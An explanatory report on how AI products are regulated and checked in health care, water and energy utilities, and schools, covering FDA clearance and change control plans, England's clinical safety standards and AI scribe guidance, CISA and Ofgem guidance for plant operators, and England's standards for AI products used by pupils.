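Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the de novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, usually with clinical trials. A 510(k) application may contain only tests on stored data, so clearance doesn't prove that patients do better with the product. But unlike a release evaluation, the FDA's review covers a particular product for a stated use.

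A maker normally has to apply again before significantly changing a device. That would be slow for software that improves every few months, so the FDA lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes described in it without new submissions, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The FDA first finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version is its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

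A plan has three parts, according to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*: the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays (the details are invented). Its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the company writes |
|---|---|
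| Planned change | Retrain the model on images from portable X-ray machines |
| Method | Test each new version on 1,000 images kept out of training, and release it only if it misses no more collapsed lungs than the old version and raises no more false alarms |
| Effects | Check whether better results on portable machines make results on fixed machines worse |

A version that meets these limits could go to hospitals at once. Finding broken ribs as well would be a new use, so the company would have to go back to the FDA for that.

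The main strength of such a plan is that the company sets the pass mark before it sees the results, so it can't lower the mark for a disappointing version. But if the company tests many versions on the same 1,000 images, one may eventually pass because it happens to suit those images.

### How the FDA treats products built on language models

The FDA has no separate route for products built on general-purpose language models. It regulates products mainly according to their intended use, and its decision-support guidance treats AI as one of several methods a maker might use. The agency's outside advisers discussed generative AI devices in November 2024 and AI products for mental health a year later. By the second meeting, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health.

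Language models do not easily meet the exemption's fourth condition. The FDA recommends that makers describe the studies that validated their software and the data used to develop it, so that doctors can judge whether the data represents their own patients. An integrator that rents a model can run the studies but can't describe training data it has never seen.

Document retrieval partly solves this problem. If the ward assistant shows the guideline passage it used, with the date, the doctor can check the dose against it. An answer that comes only from the model's training has no such source. The FDA says, in an example about software that drafts radiology reports, that a product remains a device if nobody can verify that its information comes from accepted sources. The same reasoning would be a reason to treat a ward assistant that relies only on its training as a device.

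### Voluntary guidance for US hospitals

When a product is not subject to FDA review, the hospital has to decide for itself whether the product is safe. The main national advice comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group. They published their first joint guidance in September 2025 (CHAI, 2025).

The Joint Commission's AI guidance for healthcare organizations has seven elements. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists governance, patient privacy, data security, continuing quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety events. The other two are risk and bias assessment, and staff training. According to 24x7, hospitals should also have policies for local validation, in which they test a product on their own patients.

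Local validation would have shown Michigan's hospital that the first Epic sepsis model performed much worse there than Epic's figures suggested. Michigan had researchers who could do this test, but a small hospital may not. CHAI's earlier idea of shared testing laboratories ran into a political dispute.

*Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues) points out that the guidance is not binding. When the partnership began, The Joint Commission (2025) said it would spread good practice in more than 80% of US health care organisations and programmes, but that figure is the reach it hopes for, not the share that follow the advice. The two bodies also plan detailed playbooks and a voluntary certificate. Hospitals would have a stronger reason to comply if the Joint Commission made local validation a condition of accreditation.

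### England's paired safety standards

England's binding standards for health software predate the current language models. DCB0129 applies to the supplier, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital, GP practice or other organisation that deploys the software. Under each standard, the organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing risk. It also writes a safety case and keeps a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how serious each hazard is and what controls it.

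The pair works much like the guarantees and assumptions in the chlorine example. The supplier might assume in its safety case that a doctor reads each draft. The hospital then checks whether this happens on its own wards, and lists further hazards from its own computers, staff and patients.

NHS England, which runs England's health service, applies the standards to AI scribes in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. The hospital should ask for the supplier's safety case and then complete its own safety case, hazard log and monitoring plan. It has to do this whether or not the scribe is a medical device. The supplier must also follow the rules during a pilot, which may last at most four months.

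Suppose a hospital wants an AI scribe for its outpatient clinics. The hazards below come mostly from NHS England's guidance, and the controls are illustrations:

| Hazard | In the supplier's log | In the hospital's log |
|---|---|---|
| The note records a diagnosis that the patient only wondered about | Test drafts against recorded consultations, and let the doctor see the transcript | Give doctors time to read each draft, and audit a sample |
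| The product mishears patients with some accents or speech disorders | Measure errors for each group | Try the product with local patients, and type the notes where it fails |
| The note ends up in the wrong patient's record | Connect the scribe directly to the record system, so nobody has to copy and paste | Test the connection on the hospital's own system |
| A doctor asks the scribe to suggest a diagnosis | Block such requests | Train staff in the approved uses, and look for workarounds |

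The supplier's safeguard in the first row works only if the hospital gives doctors time to read the drafts they approve. If the clinic books patients so tightly that doctors approve drafts unread, the supplier's argument no longer holds at that clinic, and the hospital's safety officer is best placed to notice.

Somebody also has to read the supplier's documents critically. NHS England runs a registry of AI scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves. NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their documents are complete, and it doesn't endorse any supplier. The first person to read the documents critically may therefore be a safety officer at the hospital. Two hospitals that buy the same scribe may duplicate this work, or each may assume the other has done it.

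### How much a hospital's audits can detect

NHS England wants hospitals to collect their own monitoring data and not rely on the manufacturer's. For rare errors, this takes a large sample. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error, about the rate in the California pilot, and doctors correct nine out of ten of these. One final note in 200 would then contain a serious error. If the hospital audits 50 notes a month, it has a 22% chance of finding at least one such error in any month:

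1 − (1 − 0.005)^50 ≈ 0.22

If an update doubled the error rate, the chance of finding an error in a month's audit would rise only to 39%, so the hospital could learn very little from a month without errors. By the rule of three, it would need to audit about 600 notes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error at the original rate. Hospitals that use the same scribe could reach that number sooner by pooling their results.

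An auditor who has only the finished note can't tell what is missing from it. The hospital therefore has to decide before launch how long to keep recordings or transcripts, weighing auditors' need for them against patients' privacy.

### Which AI scribes are medical devices in Britain

For a year, NHS England also expected AI scribes to be medical devices. In June 2025 it told the health service that any product that summarises consultations needed at least Class I status, according to SSLMCs, a group of local medical committees. Class I is for the lowest-risk devices, and makers declare for themselves that these devices meet the rules. Devices in higher classes need a certificate from an outside body.

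That expectation ended on 29 July 2026, when the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). Under this guidance, a scribe is not a device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation, drafts letters, or suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud. A clinician has to review the result. A scribe that suggests diagnoses or treatments, or orders tests by itself, is a device.

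Whether software counts as a medical device also depends on what its manufacturer claims. In one of the MHRA's examples, two scribes do the same thing, but only one is a device, because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A general disclaimer doesn't exempt a product if the company makes medical claims in its sales material.

Doctors' groups objected. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that a summary is never neutral, because the model selects what is important enough to include. If the summary omits a patient's mention of chest pain, a doctor who later relies on the note may not know about it. The college also fears that blame for errors will fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals. *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), from the trade association techUK, welcomed the clarity.

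The college is right that a missing symptom can affect treatment, but Class I status gave patients less protection before launch than it might seem, because no outside body examined the product. Patients lose more protection after launch when a scribe falls outside the device rules. Those rules require makers to monitor their products and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Where they don't apply, hospitals depend more on DCB0129, DCB0160 and their contracts.

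On the same day, the heads of NHS England's digital services and the MHRA wrote to hospital leaders about those contracts. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) tells boards to secure rights to audit the supplier and manage changes, including changes to the AI model. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body has since opened an investigation into AI scribes in hospitals, according to its *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026).

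### The AI Airlock and the national commission

The MHRA has also been trying out new ways to regulate AI. In 2024 it began the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which companies and regulators test products together before the rules are settled. The MHRA chose products that raise difficult regulatory issues, including one that uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from national guidelines. The pilot produced four case studies and an independent evaluation, according to the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service. Four cases can help a regulator decide what evidence to ask for, but they are too few to show how often such products fail.

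In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent commission on the regulation of AI in health care. Of the 761 responses to its call for evidence, 73% disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, as reported in HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such a call tend to have strong views, so this is weak evidence of what clinicians or patients in general think.

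The commission reported on 10 September 2026. Its most distinctive proposal is staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new product would start under close supervision in a few places and be authorised for wider use once it was shown to work there. The commission also wants continuous monitoring of AI devices, a way for the public to look up their safety records, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

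Contracts between companies and hospitals should state which risk controls each party will maintain, so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The commission found that many AI products are self-declared Class I devices whose risks are poorly understood, and thought some needed more oversight. It also wants the MHRA to be able to authorise changes to products in advance, much as the FDA does with change control plans.

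Staged authorisation would produce evidence from doctors using the product on real patients, which neither a benchmark nor a 510(k) file contains. It would work only in hospitals that can supervise closely and count errors properly. These are likely to be large teaching hospitals, and a product that does well there might still do badly in a small one. The recommendations are advisory, and the government has promised a separate response.

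### What device makers can learn about the model

DCB0129 applies to the scribe's supplier but not to the company that trained the scribe's language model. The supplier therefore has to write a safety case for a product whose main component it can't inspect. NHS England warns that the "black-box nature" of third-party AI makes privacy risks hard to assess, and clinical risks are hard to assess for much the same reason.

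The MHRA expects makers to reduce known hazards such as hallucination through design before using warnings. A supplier can do some of this without the developer's help by linking each sentence of a note to the place in the transcript that supports it and marking any sentence without support. That would catch much invented content, but not a symptom the model left out.

To check for omissions, the supplier needs to test the whole product on many consultations. The developer may know from its own tests or from other customers which kinds of detail the model tends to drop, and that information would help the supplier. But neither the paired standards nor the FDA's decision-support guidance requires the developer to share it, so a small supplier will probably have to find the weaknesses itself.

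### Health chatbots outside the device rules

Many people ask general chatbots health questions, with no integrator or hospital involved. The FDA exempts only software that advises health professionals, so a product meant to give patients medical recommendations is a device. Because this depends largely on what the product is meant to do, a developer can sell a general assistant, make no medical claims for it, and argue that diagnosis is not its purpose, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

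The FDA also leaves low-risk wellness products alone, a policy it kept in 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. An app that gives sleep tips might qualify, while one that tells people whether to call an ambulance for a headache should not. A general chatbot can give both kinds of advice in one conversation.

The main checks on a general chatbot are the developer's own, such as HealthBench, which scores only the model's answers. This is a serious gap, because in the British trial chatbots did not help people choose the right course of action.

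Doctors can use general chatbots too. A doctor who pastes a patient's history into a personal account bypasses the hazard log, the supplier's safety case and the audit. NHS England's guidance on scribes doesn't cover such unauthorised use, though it warns hospitals that it happens. If hospitals block the websites, doctors may just use their own phones, so an easy-to-use approved product is probably a better remedy. The National AI Commission discussed AI sold directly to consumers in December 2025, but none of the four main proposals in the MHRA's announcement of its report deals specifically with general chatbots.

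### When the developer updates the model

Change control plans work best when the device maker trains its own model. The X-ray company can describe its next version because it decides what goes into it. An integrator that relies on a hosted model may not know what changed in a new version. It could write a plan to switch to a new model after certain tests, but the FDA would then have to accept a change that nobody could describe in advance. If the product is not a device, the FDA doesn't review the update.

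British rules leave the same difficulty. The MHRA tells manufacturers to reconsider, each time they change their product, whether the device rules apply to it. A new model might start adding likely diagnoses to summaries without anyone asking for them. The MHRA says such unintended outputs don't by themselves give a product a new purpose, but it expects the manufacturer to design the product to behave as described. The manufacturer can do that only if it tests the new model before doctors use it.

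Suppose a developer gives three months' notice that it will retire the model version a scribe runs on. The supplier spends two months testing the replacement and revising its DCB0129 safety case, then sends the results to 100 hospitals. Each has a month to review them, update its own hazard log and retrain staff if the notes look different. A hospital that audits 50 notes a month would be unlikely to detect a doubling of serious errors in that time. Its contract with the supplier may let it object to the new model, but only the developer can keep the old version running.

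## How AI is checked in water and energy utilities

The FDA reviews some medical AI before it goes on sale, but no American agency does this for software that recommends chlorine doses. A water utility therefore has to decide for itself whether the software is safe. The most detailed advice comes from cybersecurity agencies and an energy regulator, and almost none of it is binding.

### Advice and direct control

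Utilities used AI long before language models. They forecast demand to decide how many pumps or power stations to run. United Utilities in north-west England has used leak-detection software that sorts sound recordings from pipes. Other software uses vibration or temperature to predict when a machine will fail, or recommends doses of treatment chemicals. Utilities mostly use language models to answer staff questions and summarise records.

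Engineers often divide a plant's computers into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0, through controllers and control rooms, to the office network at levels 4 and 5. According to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they sometimes use data copied from the plant.

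A wrong forecast or recommended dose does no harm until someone acts on it, but an AI system that controls a pump directly can carry out a wrong action before anyone notices. This distinction is less clear in practice, because an operator who accepts every recommendation has in effect given the system control.

There are few documented cases of language models in control rooms. In 2024 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) described its eGridGPT project as the first research on using language models for decisions in a power grid control room. Choi's later slides, *Control Room of the Future*, describe a tool that helps with alarms and runs on local computers, but they don't mention any utility that has installed it. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, has announced a partnership with Microsoft to use AI in planning and operations, according to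 RTO Insider's *artificial intelligence (AI)*. The announcement alone doesn't establish what the AI may do without a person's approval.

### The December 2025 guidance

Nine cybersecurity and security agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, published the joint guidance on 3 December 2025. Its four principles cover AI in the operational technology of all critical infrastructure.

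The first is to understand AI, including how it fails and how it affects the people who use it. The agencies warn that operators may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. They suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

Under the second principle, the operator should ask whether the plant needs AI, and first consider whether an established technology would do the job. The agencies give a fictional example of a company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The company requires only that false alarms be rare, but a real utility would also need to set a numerical limit on them.

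The third principle is governance and assurance, which includes assigning responsibilities, auditing the system and testing it. The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of industrial plants.

The fourth is to build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Operators should log what the AI receives and produces, define safe limits and know how often it raises false alarms compared with real ones. As with sepsis alerts, most alarms may be false when failures are rare. If 2 of a utility's 200 pumps will fail this month, software that flags 90% of failing pumps and 5% of healthy ones will flag about 12 pumps, about 10 of them healthy.

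CISA and its partner agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, mainly because a model can produce plausible but false information.

It is unclear whether this rules out a chlorine adviser built on a language model. Elsewhere, the guidance allows AI that supports operators' decisions, and an operator would enter each dose. But the dose affects people's safety, and an operator on a busy night shift may not assess it independently. A utility could follow the intent of the guidance by calculating the dose with a conventional formula and using the language model to explain it or find the relevant page of the manual.

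Following the guidance is voluntary, as the agencies state. It sets no acceptable error rate or minimum trial length, so two plants could both claim to follow it after very different amounts of testing.

### What to demand from vendors

Some industrial equipment now comes with AI built in, and a utility may not realise that a feature depends on a model or an internet connection. The agencies advise operators to write several demands into their contracts:

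- a full description of the AI features and a list of the software components, including where any model runs
- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- limits on whether the vendor can train models on the plant's data
- the ability to run without a constant connection to the internet or the vendor's cloud
- the power to switch AI features off.

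The demand for notice goes beyond the usual practice of reporting security flaws. If a vendor learns that its adviser misreads a unit, it would have to tell every customer, even if no attacker could exploit the mistake. But the vendor is usually the integrator and can only pass on what it knows, so it would need a similar clause in its own contract with the model's developer.

Products that use a hosted frontier model are difficult to run without the internet. An integrator could install an open-weight model at the plant instead. That would make change control easier, but the integrator or the utility would have to install any fixes.

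The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends copies of its data out to the AI, and the AI has no permanent connection back into the plant. An attacker who took over the AI could not use it to reach the pumps but could make it give bad advice, so the operator would still need a way to recognise bad advice.

### Testing without endangering the supply

A utility can't experiment with the dose in a town's drinking water. The agencies therefore recommend trying a product first on test equipment, then in more realistic set-ups as it matures, and only then in the working plant.

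The cheapest test is a simulation, in which a computer model of the plant responds to the AI's decisions. Engineers can simulate a storm, a stuck sensor and a failed pump in one afternoon. The results are reliable only if the model is accurate. For example, if the real river carries a kind of mud that the simulated one doesn't, the test will miss any mistakes that mud would cause the AI to make.

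In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect a real industrial controller to a simulated plant, and the controller behaves as it would at the waterworks. This can expose faults that don't appear in a pure simulation, such as an instruction that arrives too late or a dose in milligrams per litre that the controller reads as kilograms per hour. When engineers don't need to model physical effects, they can save time by using software copies of controllers.

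A silent trial then adds the plant's real sensors and water. But the operators still set the doses, so the trial can't show how an AI meant to control equipment would respond to the results of its own doses. For example, the AI might react to a low chlorine reading by overdosing, then cut the dose too far in response to the high reading that follows. This cycle can't develop in a silent trial because the operators keep the chlorine steady. A simulation can reveal it, so a utility needs both tests.

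When the AI finally gets some control, a separate conventional controller can enforce limits on it. An invented set of rules for chlorine might look like this:

| Rule in the conventional controller | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Accept only doses between 0.5 and 2 milligrams per litre | A wildly wrong dose |
| Change the dose by at most 0.1 every 10 minutes | A sudden jump within the permitted range |
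| Ignore any instruction more than 2 minutes old | Acting on old advice after the AI or the network has stopped |
| Return to the ordinary control program if a second sensor disagrees | Following an AI that relies on a faulty sensor |

If the AI wrongly raises its dose setting from 1 to 2 milligrams per litre, the second rule spreads the increase over 100 minutes, which gives staff time to notice. The rule can also cause harm, because after heavy rain the water may need 1.8 milligrams per litre, and germs would survive in the water during the 80 minutes the dose took to reach that level. The engineers could let the ordinary control program raise the dose faster than the AI can, but they would need to test this exception as thoroughly as the rule.

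CISA and its partner agencies want operators to set in advance the thresholds for returning to non-AI control. They also advise adding AI failures to existing emergency plans, with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. Emergency drills could include running the plant by hand for a whole shift.

### Studies of AI control

Published studies of AI control in water are often based on simulation. *Data-driven predictive energy optimization in a wastewater pumping station* (Filipe, Bessa and colleagues, 2019) describes an AI controller designed for the pumps at a real station. The station normally kept its tank near a fixed level. The AI let the level vary and used forecasts of incoming wastewater to choose the pump speeds. It was trained by reinforcement learning on synthetic data, so it did not need training on the real pumps.

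Over 90 days, the AI controller used 16.7% less electricity than the existing method and caused 97% fewer alarms for tank levels above 7.2 metres. These figures appear to be calculated rather than measured on live pumps, so their accuracy depends on how closely the calculation matched the real tank.

The study also found that the controller could save more energy if the operator accepted more alarms. The AI therefore traded off the alarm level against electricity use, and could exceed that level if the saving was large enough. That may be acceptable for an alarm, but a utility that wanted to prevent an overflow would need a separate switch that starts the pumps regardless of the AI's output.

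At least one study has tested AI at a real drinking water treatment plant, though it tested prediction rather than control. *GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) found that a system that kept learning from new readings made better predictions than one that stopped learning before it went into use. But as a system adapts to the river, it becomes less like the version engineers tested, which complicates safety checks. Fixed limits in a conventional controller are useful here because they don't change as the AI learns.

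The best-known example of live AI control comes from the cooling plants at Google's data centres. These are not utilities, and a mistake would overheat computers rather than contaminate anyone's water. In 2018 Google described a system that read thousands of sensors every five minutes and chose the settings predicted to use the least energy. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence. The data centre's own control system then checked each remaining action against the operators' limits, and staff could return to the conventional rules at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%, which is the company's own figure.

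### Research assumptions and plant conditions

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has examined why promising protections for AI often don't suit working plants. Its August 2026 review, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, draws on 226 sources about advanced AI and the security of critical infrastructure.

Researchers usually assume they can repeat an experiment offline, with plenty of data and a clear boundary around the system. Many proposed defences also require full access to the model or frequent retraining. A waterworks runs day and night, has few opportunities for testing, and mixes new software with controllers that may be decades old. Its staff can't inspect a vendor's model, and they can't tolerate many false alarms. A defence that works in the laboratory may therefore be impossible to install at a waterworks.

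Thapa and colleagues derive five criteria from these conditions. Applied to the chlorine adviser, they lead to questions like these:

| Criterion | Question for the waterworks |
|---|---|
| Time from detection to containment | How long after the adviser goes wrong is the dose safe again? |
| Explainability | Can the operator tell from the screen whether to trust this recommendation or fall back? |
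| Resistance to attack | Is the dose still safe if someone plants a false dosing manual and tampers with a sensor as well? |
| Control of the supply chain | Can staff list every model, document source and update channel, and roll each one back? |
| Incident response | Who isolates the adviser, saves the evidence and calls the vendor? |

The first criterion changes what a utility measures, because detection is only part of the delay. A researcher may report that a detector spots bad advice within 10 seconds, but an operator might then need 5 minutes to check the alarm, 10 to reach a supervisor and 5 to switch to manual control. In that time, a plant that produces 500 cubic metres an hour would send out almost 170 cubic metres of badly treated water. A faster detector would barely shorten the delay, but letting the operator act without a supervisor would halve it.

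Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that the supply-chain criterion has a limit. Records of where a model came from and who changed it can show that nobody has tampered with it, but not that it recommends the right dose.

For high-risk or irreversible actions, the review recommends "bounded deployment" as the default. The AI gets narrow permissions, such as read-only access, and people can see what it does and undo it. The December guidance gives similar advice. Both documents rest mainly on expert judgement, and neither compared plants with and without these limits, so they are not independent evidence for this approach.

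The underlying research is also uneven. Of the sources in the review, 157 dealt with new abilities to attack or defend systems and only 23 with how failures spread from one system to another. Thapa and colleagues caution that these counts measure what people have published, not how often things go wrong. They included accidents only where these overlapped with security, so the review gives little attention to a dosing error with no attacker.

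### Energy regulators and the power grid

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, published AI guidance for the energy sector, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2025), in May 2025. A second edition followed a year later with more on transparency. By then AI had moved from early pilots to growing use in operations, according to *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026).

Ofgem says that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", and that the reliability of an AI component may be impossible to determine. It therefore tells companies to treat AI as one part of a larger system and to rely on the other parts for much of the safety. The chlorine calculation supports the same approach. Ofgem says that ordinary software, by contrast, may be fully tested, but large conventional programs also have far more possible inputs than anyone can try.

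Ofgem's guidance suggests several ways to catch an AI system that starts to go wrong. For example, staff can compare the real equipment with a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside it. They can use a second, different AI system as a check, although models often make the same mistakes. Ofgem also asks companies to consider side effects such as lost skills, and to plan for operators who trust the AI too much or too little.

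Ofgem is more permissive about language models than the December guidance. It says companies can adopt them successfully with the right approach, but warns that an invented answer may look just like a correct one unless someone verifies it. Ofgem is more permissive partly because it also covers customer service and energy trading, where a wrong answer is less likely to injure anyone.

Companies don't have to follow Ofgem's guidance, but they must still comply with their licences and safety law. For example, a supplier whose AI treats customers unfairly can breach its licence. Ofgem has also proposed a 12-month pilot of a technical sandbox, where companies could test AI under supervision before using it on the live system. In May 2026, it planned to announce its decision on the pilot in June and to ask for views on AI assurance that summer.

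The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for the high-voltage grid. NERC discussed AI in real-time operations in a 2024 white paper, but that paper is not binding. Its binding security standards, known as CIP, mostly predate generative AI and neither allow nor forbid it, according to an opinion post on Energy Central.

One of them, CIP-010, requires utilities to keep a baseline record of important systems, such as the software installed and the network ports in use, and to control changes to it. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that when a vendor updates a hosted model, an AI tool may behave differently even though nothing in the baseline has changed. Ampyx sells advice on these standards, but the gap is real. A utility could close much of it by adding the model's version to its baseline and refusing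 any product whose vendor won't disclose the version.

NERC has also joined an industry project run by EPRI, an electricity research institute. The project, SAFERai.power, will produce a list of ways AI can fail, an open-source assessment toolkit and templates for recording evidence, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. Both technology companies and utilities will fill in the templates, which could work like the guarantees and assumptions that link a developer to a deployer. The named founding members include Microsoft, Nvidia and many large utilities, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If the companies that train the models don't take part, the templates may contain little information about those models.

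The International Society of Automation (2025), a professional body for control engineers, proposes clear rules ("bright-line criteria") for which uses of AI are acceptable in industrial control, and treats generative AI separately from older machine learning. A small utility could apply such rules without an AI specialist. But a ban based on the type of model could exclude a well-protected product and allow a badly tested one.

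### What binds a drinking-water utility

None of the nine agencies behind the December guidance regulates drinking water, and no drinking-water regulator in the United States or Britain appears to have issued binding rules specifically on AI. NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure would be voluntary. The EU's rules for high-risk AI will apply to some products used in water systems, but only from December 2027.

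The existing binding rules apply to the water, whether a person or an AI system chose the chemical dose. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits chlorine to an annual average of 4 milligrams per litre. If the water comes from rivers or lakes, the chlorine level entering the pipes must not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours.

These limits would catch an AI adviser that persistently underdosed, but they are much less sensitive to an error that lasts an hour. If a town's water normally contains 1 milligram per litre, an hour at 20 milligrams per litre would raise the true annual average by only about 0.002 milligrams per litre. The utility would probably have to warn the public, but it could still be within the annual limit.

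American water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people must also assess the risks to their systems, including electronic and automated ones, and review the assessment every five years. An AI adviser connected to the plant would reasonably fall under this law. But a review every five years is infrequent for a product whose model may change several times a year, and the law doesn't require a silent trial or a test of the fallback.

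Stricter federal rules could meet resistance. In 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water utilities, then withdrew the instruction after several states and two water associations challenged it in court. Many states do require utilities to get approval before making major changes to their treatment process. A new chemical or filter would normally need approval, but software that recommends a different dose through the same pump may not.

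## How AI is checked in schools

Schools have no instrument that gives an immediate reading of most of the harm an AI tutor could do, as waterworks have for chlorine, because much of that harm builds up slowly. Pupils may learn less maths or come to depend on a chatbot for company. They may also see material unsuitable for their age, and their records may reach companies the school has never heard of.

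Little of this would lead to an incident report. A British school normally has to tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours about a leak that puts people at risk, but nobody has to report that a class learned less algebra than it should have. Early signs can look good. In the Turkish trial, pupils with the plain chatbot solved more practice problems but then did worse on the test.

### England's product safety standards

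England's standards for generative AI products in schools first appeared in January 2025. The current version, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), dates from 19 January 2026 and adds sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. The standards are guidance, not law, though they overlap with data protection law and the Online Safety Act. Several of the strictest sections cover only products that pupils use, so a lesson planner for teachers has fewer standards to meet.

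Filters have to work throughout a conversation and handle images, other languages and misspellings. They should also work on a pupil's own phone when it is logged in to a school account. The product has to log what pupils type and what it replies, and alert staff when a pupil looks for harmful material or discloses something worrying. Before activating the product, the supplier must confirm the contact details of the school's designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection.

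The department expects suppliers to test with a realistic range of users, including children if the product is for them, and to test every new version or model before release. Testing has to be "sufficient" and filtering has to work "effectively and reliably", but the department sets no pass mark, so two suppliers with very different failure rates could both claim to comply.

Suppliers must explain what data they collect and where it goes, in language children understand. They can't use personal data commercially, for example to train a model, without a lawful basis. They also need a parent's permission to train on a pupil's essay, because the pupil owns the copyright.

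Under the cognitive standards, a product should not give final answers by default. It should start with hints, ask the pupil to try a first step, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also tell teachers how often pupils try to get it to do their thinking for them. A product that followed these rules would resemble GPT Tutor in the Turkish trial, which avoided the plain chatbot's harm but did not measurably raise test scores. Suppliers should publish a plan for measuring their product's effects on children's development, but the plan need not include a controlled trial.

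To discourage emotional dependence, the product should avoid phrases such as "I think", flattery, and names or avatars that suggest a person, except in short role-play exercises. It should have time limits that only staff can lift. It also has to look for signs of distress, such as mentions of self-harm, bursts of use at night and phrases like "no one will help". It should then direct the pupil to human help and, where necessary, alert the safeguarding lead.

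### What falls on the supplier and on the school

Most of these duties fall on the supplier, which is usually the integrator. If only the model's developer can meet a standard, the supplier still has to make sure the developer meets it. A small company that rents a model from OpenAI or Google may have little evidence of this beyond the developer's published documents.

The school has to read the reports, respond to the alerts and record its reasons when it overrides a time limit. It also has duties under England's statutory safeguarding guidance, which changed on 1 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *KCSIE 2026* (2026), a senior leader must now review filtering and monitoring at least once a year, check that filters work on internet-connected devices in all relevant locations, and keep a record. A supplier could change the tutor's model between reviews.

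Checking alerts could take up much of the safeguarding lead's week. Suppose pupils have 5,000 conversations a week with an AI tutor, and 10 give real cause for concern. If the product catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it sends 59 alerts, of which 50 are false. Checking them all, at ten minutes each, would take almost ten hours. The department's broad list of warning signs makes false alerts likely, since a pupil revising for a psychology exam will mention depression.

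Some alerts will also arrive late at night or during the holidays. The standards call for high-risk alerts to reach the safeguarding lead "within an agreed timescale" but leave the school and the supplier to set it.

### Who checks that suppliers comply

Nobody yet certifies that a product meets the English standards, and suppliers assess themselves. Nine days after the January update, Teachmate (2026) published a table of how its platform for teachers met each standard. Two of its executives knew the standards well because they had helped the department develop them, but that does not replace an outside check. Oak National Academy, a public body that produces teaching materials, also judged its own lesson assistant against the standards, as Urquhart describes in *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards*. The day after the update, Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the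 EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected that many tools in schools would not yet meet the new sections.

Audits of data protection suggest he may be right. The Information Commissioner's Office's *ICO statement on 'Edtech examined' report* (2026) describes the regulator's audits of 28 education technology companies in 2024 and 2025. The auditors made 596 recommendations, about 21 per company, and the companies accepted and carried out 98% of them. A recommendation may concern something minor and doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke the law. Some companies had misunderstood whether they or the school were legally responsible for pupils' data, particularly when the companies used it to develop products. These companies had agreed to be audited and were bound by data protection law, so compliance with voluntary standards that nobody audits is probably worse.

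In October 2026 the government said it would consult on a certification scheme, after a pilot found that schools struggled to tell which products would meet their needs (Kenney, *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*, 2026). It published the consultation a month later. The Department for Education would run the scheme and might make it compulsory if too few companies joined (Lucas, *Ed tech certification scheme*, 2026). The proposals cover AI tutors, platforms for pupils with special needs and the systems that hold school records (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026).

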